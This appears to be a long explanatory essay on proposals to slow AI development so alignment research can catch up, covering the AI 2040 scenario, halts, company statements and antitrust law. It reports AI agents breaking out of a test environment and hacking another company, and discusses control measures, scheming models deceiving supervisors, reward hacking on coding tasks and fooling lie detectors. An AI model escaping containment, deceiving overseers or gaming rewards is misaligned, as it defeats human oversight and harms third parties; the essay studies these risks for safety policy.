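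The best answer is to train the AI on how careful people change their minds, instead of on what they currently believe. Developers may not know the right answer about alignment, but they can often recognise whether someone responds sensibly to new evidence. They could start with a system that does three months of research as well as a good human researcher would, and have it help build one that can be trusted with six months, doubling the period each time. Getting from three months to 25 years takes about seven doublings. If each step had an independent 95% chance of preserving good judgement, all seven would succeed about 70% of the time, or about 93% of the time if each step had a 99% chance. Systems that notice and repair one another's faults could improve these odds.

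This is a reasonable answer to the example of the foundation, because it doesn't require the judges to be right already. But it only works if the first system is honest and if skill at judging evidence carries over from questions people can settle to questions they can't. People have also found it hard to replace one person's long stretch of thought with many short ones by others, because much of what the first person understood never gets written down.

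### Whether a company would listen to its own AI

Even a successful handoff might not slow AI development. A system with good judgement might conclude that its company has been reckless and tell the staff. Redwood Research worries that the company would then have a reason to train this honesty away, or to avoid building systems with good judgement. The company might also ignore advice to slow down.

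Redwood gives the example of leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. They would consider even an international agreement that removed the danger a bad deal. Plan C lets leaders who may think this way decide when to pause.

Public opinion could also lead companies to act less safely. *Types of Handoff to AIs* predicts that handoffs will become a heated political issue. Announcing a handoff sounds more alarming than announcing a more powerful model, so a company may deny that it is handing anything over while it keeps training stronger systems and checks less and less of their work. It would then take on most of the risk of a handoff without having prepared for it.

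## The AI 2040 scenario and the case for a pause without AI researchers

A company that uses its lead to work on safety gets a few months. AI 2040, a scenario published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could get about a decade by slowing down together. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the two countries delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include Greenblatt, Larsen, Lifland and Kokotajlo.

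Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario assumes American leaders make good decisions throughout. Everyone else behaves as the authors think they really would, which includes cheating when it benefits them. The scenario therefore tests whether a deal could work if American leaders wanted one, and gives no reason to expect that they will. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a guide to the scenario and its supplements, reports that the authors put the chance of anyone carrying out the plan at 3 to 15%.

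### A deal that does not depend on trust

In the scenario, the American president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. China shares the United States' fears and also worries about what the Americans might do if they reached superintelligence first.

Checks are crude in the first year of the deal. Owners of large data centres and the companies that supply them declare their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. According to Hamamoto, the declarations start with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip that forecasters use as a unit of computing power). Within a year they cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100s. Inspectors can't trace about 1% of sales to a location. Satellite images reveal half of those chips, and governments offer money and an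 amnesty to whoever holds the rest.

Meanwhile, all new training stops. Companies can keep running their existing models, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that no one is training new models. Alexander thinks these devices would take one or two years to develop. They would probably be cheap. 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the first set of hardware at a few billion dollars and the later cost at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

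Training restarts in 2030, once most of the world has joined. Companies still build and sell their own models, but they train them in monitored data centres and keep their capabilities below a ceiling. The United States and China raise the ceiling together and at the same rate.

They also try to make progress come from more chips rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm that has leaked. But if the deal breaks down after several years of building, the race resumes with far more chips, which the researcher Tom Davidson compares to dry tinder.

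AI 2040 deals with this through "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia, so that each country's chips are within easy reach of its rival. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Larsen accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if this threat works, the monitoring is reliable, and fast growth in computing power brings large benefits, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

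The politics of a deal may be harder than the engineering. One critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada on the grounds that the United States could easily invade. Others doubt that China would sign. Alexander argues that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie, but the scenario does not give it one. Hamamoto reports that the United States gets 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Critics think China would reject terms that locked in American superiority and the United States would reject equality, which would leave no terms acceptable to both. Mowshowitz agrees that this is a serious difficulty, but thinks the gains from a deal would be large enough to make one possible.

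Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should first regulate its own companies, which would also slow the Chinese developers who build on their advances, and then invite China to do the same.

### How long the pause at expert level lasts

Between 2030 and 2035 the ceiling rises until AI systems are as good as the top human experts in every field, and then it stops rising.

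Summaries of the scenario differ on how long the pause at expert level lasts. Alexander writes that the world spends about ten years at this level working on alignment, which conflicts with his own account that the pause starts in the mid-2030s and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In Hamamoto's list of the scenario's chapters, scaling pauses in the 2035 chapter and resumes in the 2040 chapter, so the pause lasts five years. Ten years is roughly the length of the whole slowdown, counted from 2030.

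| Years in AI 2040 | Limit on AI capabilities |
|---|---|
| 2029 | No new training; existing models stay in use |
| 2030 to 2035 | Ceiling rises to the level of top human experts |
| 2035 to 2040 | Ceiling stays at that level |
| From 2040 | Careful scaling towards superintelligence |

AI 2040 forecasts that without a deal, AI would go from expert level to superintelligence in two months. The pause makes that step take about 30 times as long.

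The research takes five years in the story, but the plan doesn't limit it to five years. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue for as long as necessary. Alexander says it can also continue after people begin handing power to AI systems. If those systems advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, he thinks people should wait.

The pause limits the capability of AI systems but not their number. In the scenario, that number keeps growing as factories make more chips, which makes the American economy grow by about 50% in 2032. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called growth on that scale "science fantasy". The alignment plan could still work with much slower growth, but there would be fewer chips for research, and governments would have less money to keep voters' support.

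### Getting honest research from models nobody trusts yet

When the pause starts, people don't know whether the expert-level models are aligned. They might be, since today's models are somewhat misaligned and still do useful work. But the plan does not count on it and relies on AI control instead.

Alexander describes data centres with such slow outside connections that a model would need decades to copy itself out. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves for storage devices. Models from other companies and countries watch everything the research models do and report anything suspicious to people. Testers, including AI systems playing the part of a misaligned model, keep trying to break the security. Researchers also create some truly misaligned models under extreme precautions, to find out how good such models are at hacking and at manipulating people. If a model did escape, people would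 try to make a deal with it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, asks why anyone should expect an AI system of 2035 to keep such a deal.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and then hacked another company, Hugging Face, which shows how far companies are from this standard. The environment was much less secure than the data centres in AI 2040, but the agents were also less capable than top human experts at most things. Developers would have to get much better at controlling expert-level AIs, and the deal gives them about six years to do so.

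The next stage is to make models that do alignment research in good faith. They must not fake their results, but they don't have to behave well in every imaginable situation. Kokotajlo expects this to come from better tools for reading a model's internal workings, cleaner training data and redesigned training. He gives two examples of how more time would help. Companies often train models on coding tasks where the only way to get a reward is to cheat. They know about this, but in a race they have more urgent things to do than fix every task. With more time, they could also keep models that reason in readable English, even if an unreadable design were five times more efficient. A company that did this alone would fall behind, but under the deal its rivals would have to do the same.

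At this stage, people need to know whether the models' research is honest, but some of their best evidence comes from the models themselves. With five years instead of a few months, people can wait to see whether predictions come true and give the same question to models that different companies trained separately. These checks help least with conceptual arguments about superintelligence.

AI 2040 relies heavily on lie detectors to get around this, and in its scenario they work reliably on AI systems by 2037. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* estimates about a 70% chance that they will work in time. It also points out that a misaligned model could pass a lie detector if it believed it was aligned.

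Once people have trustworthy models, they run huge numbers of them to search for AI designs whose safety people can understand or even prove. By 2038 engineers can write goals directly into a model's network instead of training it and hoping it picks up the right ones. Alexander's best case is a new, more mathematical kind of AI, with a proof that it is aligned or at least accepts correction. Such a proof would cover only the property someone had specified, so people would still have to decide what that property should be. In the scenario, they spend part of the pause debating this, including whether AI systems should obey governments or follow the wishes of humanity as a whole.

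By 2040 people trust the AI systems enough to give them control of things like nuclear weapons, so that no human can launch a coup or start a war. Presidents and parliaments still make ordinary policy.

### What tens of billions of researcher-years would buy

Alexander writes that once the models are trustworthy, people can put "tens of billions of researcher-years" into alignment. He does not show how he gets this number, but readers can check it against the scenario's other figures.

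Take 20 billion as an example, and suppose people trust the models for the last three of the five years. The work would then need 

20 billion / 3 ≈ 6.7 billion

copies working at human speed, or 67 million copies working 100 times faster. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a larger number. He imagined a billion AI systems thinking at 100 times human speed for a few years, which over three years would be 300 billion researcher-years.

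There are enough chips for the smaller figure. Lifland's comparison of the plans, which Hamamoto summarises, gives safety research the equivalent of 100 billion H100s running for a year. If one copy at human speed needs five H100s, that is enough for 20 billion researcher-years. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so safety research would need less than two years of the world's total computing power at that level. However, running the copies would use all the chips set aside for safety, leaving none for experiments.

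The same comparison gives one million safety-researcher-years under AI 2040, against 200 in a race at nearly full speed. These figures probably count people, since the race lasts about a year and 200 people working for a year would match its figure.

Research progress would grow much more slowly than the 20 billion researcher-years of labour. A workforce of 6.7 billion researchers is 6.7 million times as large as a field of 1,000 people. If output grows as the number of researchers to the power of 0.5, the low end of the range behind the case for an early handoff, research would go about 2,600 times faster. If the exponent is 0.3, it would go about 110 times faster. Three years would then be worth between 330 and 7,800 years of work by the original 1,000 people. That is still an enormous amount, but simply dividing 20 billion researcher-years by 1,000 people gives 20 million years, which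 is at least 2,500 times more.

Extra copies do not help at all when each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose alignment needs k steps in a row, each taking h years of thought at human speed and e years of waiting for an experiment or training run. If AI systems think v times faster than people, the steps take

k × (h/v + e) years.

With 20 steps, five years of thought per step, two months of waiting and AI systems that think 100 times faster, this comes to

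20 × (5/100 + 1/6) ≈ 4.3 years.

People working without AI would need about 103 years for the same steps, compared with 4.3 years with AI. The time saved comes entirely from AI thinking faster, and would be the same with a thousand copies as with a billion. Most of the 4.3 years is spent waiting for training runs. If each run took four months instead of two, the steps would take 7.7 years, and the pause would have to continue past 2040.

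Kokotajlo thinks the way to superintelligence may involve several new kinds of AI, each with several training runs, and that developers will sometimes have to abandon a run and start again with a different design. A large workforce can shorten this sequence a little by preparing for every possible result in advance or by testing ten designs at once, but it can't start work on an idea that depends on a result nobody has yet.

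Copies of one model might also share the same mistakes, so their opinions are not independent. Under AI 2040, dozens of companies in many countries have models of similar ability, which should give more variety than a single project. But the companies have to publish their training methods, and if they all adopt the best ones, their models may come to reason in similar ways.

### Why not three months, and why not fifty years

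Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but finds it absurd to expect a solution in three months. His main reason is that a scheming model's faults may not become apparent until it is too late to repair them. Making AI safer also takes extra time. For example, a safer design may need a longer training run. He doubts that even ten years would be enough for human researchers alone, but finds it plausible that a billion fast, honest AI researchers could finish in a few years. He told 80,000 Hours that he does not expect anyone to solve the problem in time, because he does not expect governments to provide that time.

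Lifland's estimates also depend heavily on time. He gives AI 2040's plan, an international deal, a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 40% for a company that spends part of its lead on safety and 25% for a race at nearly full speed. He has little confidence in the exact numbers, but is sure that the deal is much better than the other two.

Alexander gives several reasons why AI 2040 does not recommend that the two governments take fifty years, even though the argument that more time is better would seem to support that.

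The deal may not last that long. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A deal has an even chance of lasting ten years if its risk of collapse is 6.7% a year, and of lasting thirty years if that risk is 2.3%.

Some chips will also stay hidden. Alexander says inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Hamamoto's figures imply that the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029, so 1.5% would be 4.2 million, enough for a very large secret project if a single government held them all. AI 2040 calculates that such a project would still need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. It would also fall behind the legal projects, and by 2034 its chips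 would provide only 0.007% of the world's computing power.

The third limit comes from better algorithms and chips. Suppose training a dangerous system takes a million chips today and this number halves every year. After ten years it would take about 1,000, which a university could own and a government could easily hide. If the number halved only every three years, it would still take about 100,000. Inspections can therefore work for much longer if the deal both counts chips and slows research into algorithms.

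Alexander adds that aligned AI could help prevent other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The risk from AI falls as alignment research progresses, but these other risks keep accumulating, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. He thinks it would take decades rather than centuries to reach that point.

### Publishing the research

AI 2040 relies partly on what it calls total research transparency to slow algorithmic progress. Companies publish their algorithms, their alignment methods and the records of their training runs. Conversations with customers stay private, and the finished models stay secret so that criminals and hidden projects can't use them.

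Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, supports research transparency between the United States and China in *Total research transparency would be nice*. If the two countries can see each other's research, each can take the time it needs to be confident in its own systems, without worrying that the other is cutting corners and racing ahead. Cotra calls the idea old and simple, and thinks AI 2040 is the most comprehensive account of how things could go well even if alignment is very difficult and superintelligence would otherwise be a few years away.

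Transparency also lets outside scientists look for dangerous methods and for hidden loyalties that a company has trained into its models. It should weaken the race between companies too, because a company gains less from a better algorithm if its competitors can copy it immediately.

That last argument may be wrong. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader pointed out that open publication has driven AI research for decades. Google published the transformer design that OpenAI and Anthropic later built their models on. Researchers like to publish, and a rule requiring their employers to let them could attract more people to the field. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, found a similar argument compelling and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

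Another reader, pessimistic about the regulators, imagined an Indian company publishing a new training method, supposedly to make its model more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. By the time the small American agency has looked into it, European and American companies have copied the method. Signs that models are becoming more inclined to scheme appear only later. The president would then have to threaten other countries over an unclear measurement while handling other duties. The reader guessed that regulation like this could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most.

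*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the plan includes little about rewarding alignment research, although it can succeed only if somebody solves alignment. If companies can't profit from new algorithms, they may not profit from new safety methods either, so governments would probably have to fund the research.

### Stopping instead

Many of the people who most want a slowdown do not want AI systems to do the alignment research. MIRI researchers have proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence. It would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

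They would not scale AI up to expert level first, because they doubt that any system is both able to solve alignment and safe to use for it. The hard parts of alignment require understanding how minds form goals and what a much smarter system could do. A system that understands this well enough to make real progress may also understand how to deceive its supervisors. A weaker system would be safer, but would mostly speed up work that was not limiting progress. If no level of ability between these two is both safe and useful enough, Carlsmith's "sweet spot" does not exist, and a longer pause at expert level would not create it.

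Mowshowitz quotes another objection from Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who thinks people who use AI systems to work on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest conclusion of such research would be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and he does not expect people who have spent years and fortunes on the project to accept that. This would be a problem even if the AI systems were honest, since people could choose to listen to the ones that told them to go ahead.

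AI 2040 includes its own version of a halt, called Plan S, for "shut it all down". According to Hamamoto, a new president calls for a worldwide moratorium and China agrees. Governments track most AI chips, verify that nobody uses them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. Existing models keep running, and people can use them about twice as much as before because the chips that used to train new models are now available to run them. By the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power and all advanced chip factories. AI research becomes as shameful as human cloning, and progress falls to a tenth of its former pace or less.

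*Plan A by AI 2040* argues that shame would probably not be enough. Ordinary software research overlaps with AI research far more than ordinary biology does with cloning, so governments would constantly have to argue about what the ban covered. The review predicts that a tenfold slowdown would require intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance.

Some supporters of a halt would accept that and go further. One reader in the LessWrong discussion wanted governments to close the AI companies and make it illegal to fund AI research or train new researchers. Until that becomes possible, the reader would restrict the publication of new methods, much as the United States restricts information about nuclear weapons. This is almost the opposite of the transparency in AI 2040. In reply, another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm,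 since either could then run a superintelligence in secret. Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter rules if there was enough political will, but worried that limits on what researchers could say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

### What would happen during a long halt

In the basic inequality, T × s ≥ W, Plan S combines a very long time (T) with a small safety speedup (s) from existing models. If those models doubled the pace of alignment research, a thirty-year halt would provide 60 years' worth of it. AI 2040's three years of trusted research would provide 330 years' worth even on the low estimate, but only if the research is sound, which supporters of a halt doubt.

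Supporters of a pause without AI researchers would rely on humans, who could work on theory without much computing power. One supporter argued on LessWrong that the most promising alignment research needs hardly any chips and won't need them for decades, so a shortage of AI chips would hold back dangerous work without slowing that research.

Some would also try to produce better researchers by enhancing human intelligence through genetic or other biological methods. One reader suggested that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, it would make sense to leave the problem to people much better at solving it. They might also find ways to delay superintelligence further, or decide to make digital copies of wise people instead.

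Kokotajlo argued in replies under the AI Futures Project's announcement that raising the intelligence of most of the population would take at least 40 years, because most people would refuse the technology until the first enhanced children had grown up. He said enhancement could produce a small group of exceptionally intelligent people sooner, but many of the people racing towards superintelligence at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent, and smarter people might just get there faster. He thought better public debate or widely available lie detectors could help the world prepare just as much.

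A researcher who works on enhancement thought altering embryos was quite likely to work within a couple of decades, and enhancing adults would be much harder. If the method took 15 years to develop and the children took another 25 to become researchers, the first would start work after 40 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a halt could have at most a 1.7% risk of collapse each year.

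Others hope that a long halt would help even without enhancement, because the world might become more peaceful and better governed. One reader pointed to how much relations between France and Germany have improved since 1926, although the two countries fought a world war in that time. This reader would feel much safer about restarting AI if the United States and China were on such good terms a century from now.

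### How each side answers the other

AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than the plan the paper recommends. It recommends its own plan mainly because it expects even a well-run halt to collapse within about a decade. The race would then resume with models no safer than before, and with little new alignment research, because researchers would have had only the old models to study and work with.

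This argument is weakened by the fact that a collapse under AI 2040 would also be more dangerous. If the deal failed in 2036, the world would already have expert-level AI, which AI 2040 estimates is two months from superintelligence. Under Plan S, the world would still have the models of 2029, and even a full-speed race to superintelligence would take a year or more. AI 2040 relies on destroying the new data centres to make up the difference, which works only if they are actually destroyed. *Plan A by AI 2040* makes a better argument for continuing, which is that developers would start the new race knowing much more about alignment. That depends on whether AI systems would have produced sound research by then, which the two sides disagree about.

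Supporters of a halt could also make its collapse less dangerous. One reader suggested that if governments can agree to AI 2040, they can agree to destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines used in those factories. Rebuilding all this would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement. Factories are also easier to monitor than ideas. Kokotajlo thought this might be at least as good as AI 2040, but he worried about secret projects. A secret project with 100,000 chips would hardly matter in a world with billions of them, but it might be the most powerful AI project in a world without chip factories. After ten years of research, it could be close to automating AI development.

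The reader replied that chips wear out after about five years and that the project couldn't buy new ones. The reader also put the chance that spies would find the project above 70%, and said that governments that had blown up their own factories would be willing to bomb it. These are fair points against a small project, but they assume that the United States and China don't run secret projects themselves. The reader thought both would be too frightened of AI to try. Another participant disagreed, because each government would always gain power from a system slightly stronger than its rival's.

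Plan S also requires officials only to enforce a ban on new models, while AI 2040 requires them to decide repeatedly, for dozens of companies in many countries, whether the next increase in capability is safe. AI 2040 accepts that a halt is harder for well-meaning officials to get wrong. But its own plan gives voters a reason to support it, because the growth funds payments of $45,000 to every American adult in 2032 and more in later years. A halt would require people to give up those gains to avoid a danger that many of them do not believe in.

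The disagreement has little effect on the first year of a deal. Both plans begin by finding the world's AI chips, stopping new training and leaving existing models in use. The preferred version of Plan S would keep these measures in place for several years while governments worked out how to continue development safely, and then resume it. Soares doubts that AI 2040 would work as written, but thinks an attempt might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade world leaders to switch to a halt, which he says "has a shot". Governments could therefore begin without settling whether AI systems can do alignment research. They would have to decide when somebody proposed raising the ceiling, and by then they would have at least another year of evidence about how well existing models do this research.

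## The AI companies' 2026 call for an option to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. The statement appears in *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark wrote that AI had not reached that point but could do so sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

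Most of Favaro and Clark's evidence comes from inside Anthropic. In May 2026 Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark accept that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model quadrupled a person's output. Redwood Research put the true labour acceleration at only about 1.55 times, as the first section described.

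Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring in advance, which makes the task much easier to automate than deciding what to study.

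Favaro and Clark also have some evidence on that kind of judgement. They took 129 moments when Anthropic researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models to suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If both figures apply to Mythos Preview, its suggestions would be rated better more than half the time overall only if more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions were unhelpful.

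### An option with conditions

Favaro and Clark want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and alignment research can keep up. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped.

They expect this to be harder than nuclear arms control. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. They point out that countries took decades to build the inspections and trust behind agreements like the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and they don't think the world has that long. The Anthropic Institute promised to research verification and to bring governments and other companies together to discuss it.

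On 8 June, OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit*, in which Altman and Pachocki (2026) call for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its purposes would be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety and alignment can keep pace. Unlike Anthropic, they don't say under what conditions OpenAI would slow down, and the first goal they list for the company is to build an automated AI researcher.

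### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, employees of rival companies published the joint statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its one request is for the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signers warn that AI capabilities may soon grow too fast for people to understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

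The call had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist signed it, as did Leike and Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team.

Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first day, when about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind division. He notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was absent. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

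The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's help.

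Some signers took stronger positions in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping AI and promised to fight a permanent pause. Both could sign because the statement left open whether, when and how much to slow down. Soares would have preferred it to mention an option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with him about the danger, but thought many signers would have declined if the statement had used the word "stop".

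### What AI systems would do during a slowdown

The companies want more time, but neither company's essay nor the employees' statement specifies how long a slowdown should last (T in the basic inequality, T × s ≥ W) or how much AI would speed up alignment research (s). None of the three names a capability at which development should stop or a share of computing power for that research. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but they don't propose answers.

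Altman and Pachocki come closest to the plans in the earlier sections. They believe OpenAI won't make enough progress on alignment without AI systems that test ideas, find mistakes and work alongside its researchers. They also want the world to be able to slow down, but they never say that AI systems would continue the alignment research while capabilities stopped advancing.

Favaro and Clark describe an experiment in which Claude agents did a piece of safety research largely by themselves, but they don't connect it with the pause. They also suggest that, in a scenario where AI already builds its own successors, future models might solve alignment, or be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't. The employees' statement refers to addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight, but doesn't mention alignment research.

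This omission could matter because the employees specifically want to pace automated AI development. Governments could do that by limiting how capable new models may be, as in AI 2040, while letting companies use their existing models for unlimited alignment research. Or they could limit how much AI labour and computing power companies use for AI research. Because alignment and capabilities research use many of the same systems, the second limit would slow both unless it exempted alignment research. With an exemption, officials would have to decide which experiments count as alignment research.

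Mowshowitz quotes one commenter who does make the connection. The commenter used to think slowing down was pointless, and that a year's pause at the level of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. The commenter now thinks AI agents have sped up the best alignment researchers so much that six extra months might decide how things turn out.

Putting all this into a short public statement would probably have been a mistake. Mowshowitz makes that point about the details of any intervention, and the signers would have disagreed about those details. The companies have less excuse for leaving it out of their own essays, where they had room to explain what they would do with the time gained by slowing down.

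### From an option to a call to slow down

By August the companies were responding to misbehaviour by their own models. OpenAI paused some of its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), while Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for a pause. Neither company stopped developing stronger models.

In September Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until shared safety standards were in place, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports. He wanted those standards to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that he wanted regulators to make companies publish their progress towards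 recursive self-improvement.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He expected progress to seem fast even with the slowdown.

Amodei had considered the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause premature, because studying the alignment of that era's models was like learning human psychology from bacteria. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) attributes his change of mind to two developments. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors across the industry, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had given them. If Ball's title is right that Amodei wants two more years, that would fall within Greenblatt's Plan B, which needs the US government to secure the time.

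Amodei's proposal had three steps. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that Anthropic committed itself only to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two were requests to everyone else. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Evaluators with permanent access could help verify a slowdown, but a company can grant this access without slowing down.

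### Why an agreement might be illegal

Before the companies could coordinate, they would have to deal with American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, regardless of the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) says in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause might count as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

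Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have reduced the danger to an agreed level.

If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small because the companies have made no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. This would be easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

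The rules that would make a pause effective would also make it easier to challenge in court. Companies would need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, inspections and penalties for cheating, all of which would help to prove that an agreement exists.

Good intentions might not be a defense either. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that courts might be more lenient towards AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it of years of litigation and damages of up to three times the plaintiffs' losses.

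To address this, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver. He wrote that the government could mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them without taking part. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) points out that the companies have nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe.

Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers across the United States. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that their evidence includes the responses of Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who each publicly agreed with Amodei's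 essay on the day he published it. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they quote Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one.

To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Executives can publicly endorse the same idea without promising one another anything, so their statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed pact with inspections would be. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

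How much antitrust law restricts the companies depends on what they want to do together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For safety work, this supports Altman's view. A joint slowdown is much harder to defend because it requires companies to hold back products, whereas sharing a method for detecting scheming, for example, does not.

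Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help. Felstead wants the agencies to explain when courts should weigh the merits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. By June the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents wanted to protect joint safety work among AI companies. However, guidance does not bind the courts and would not stop customers from suing.

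The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June, Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to act soon. Amodei has since moved in this direction with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation. In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing, saying this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their encouragement would not protect the companies from a federal lawsuit.

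### Could a company just stop?

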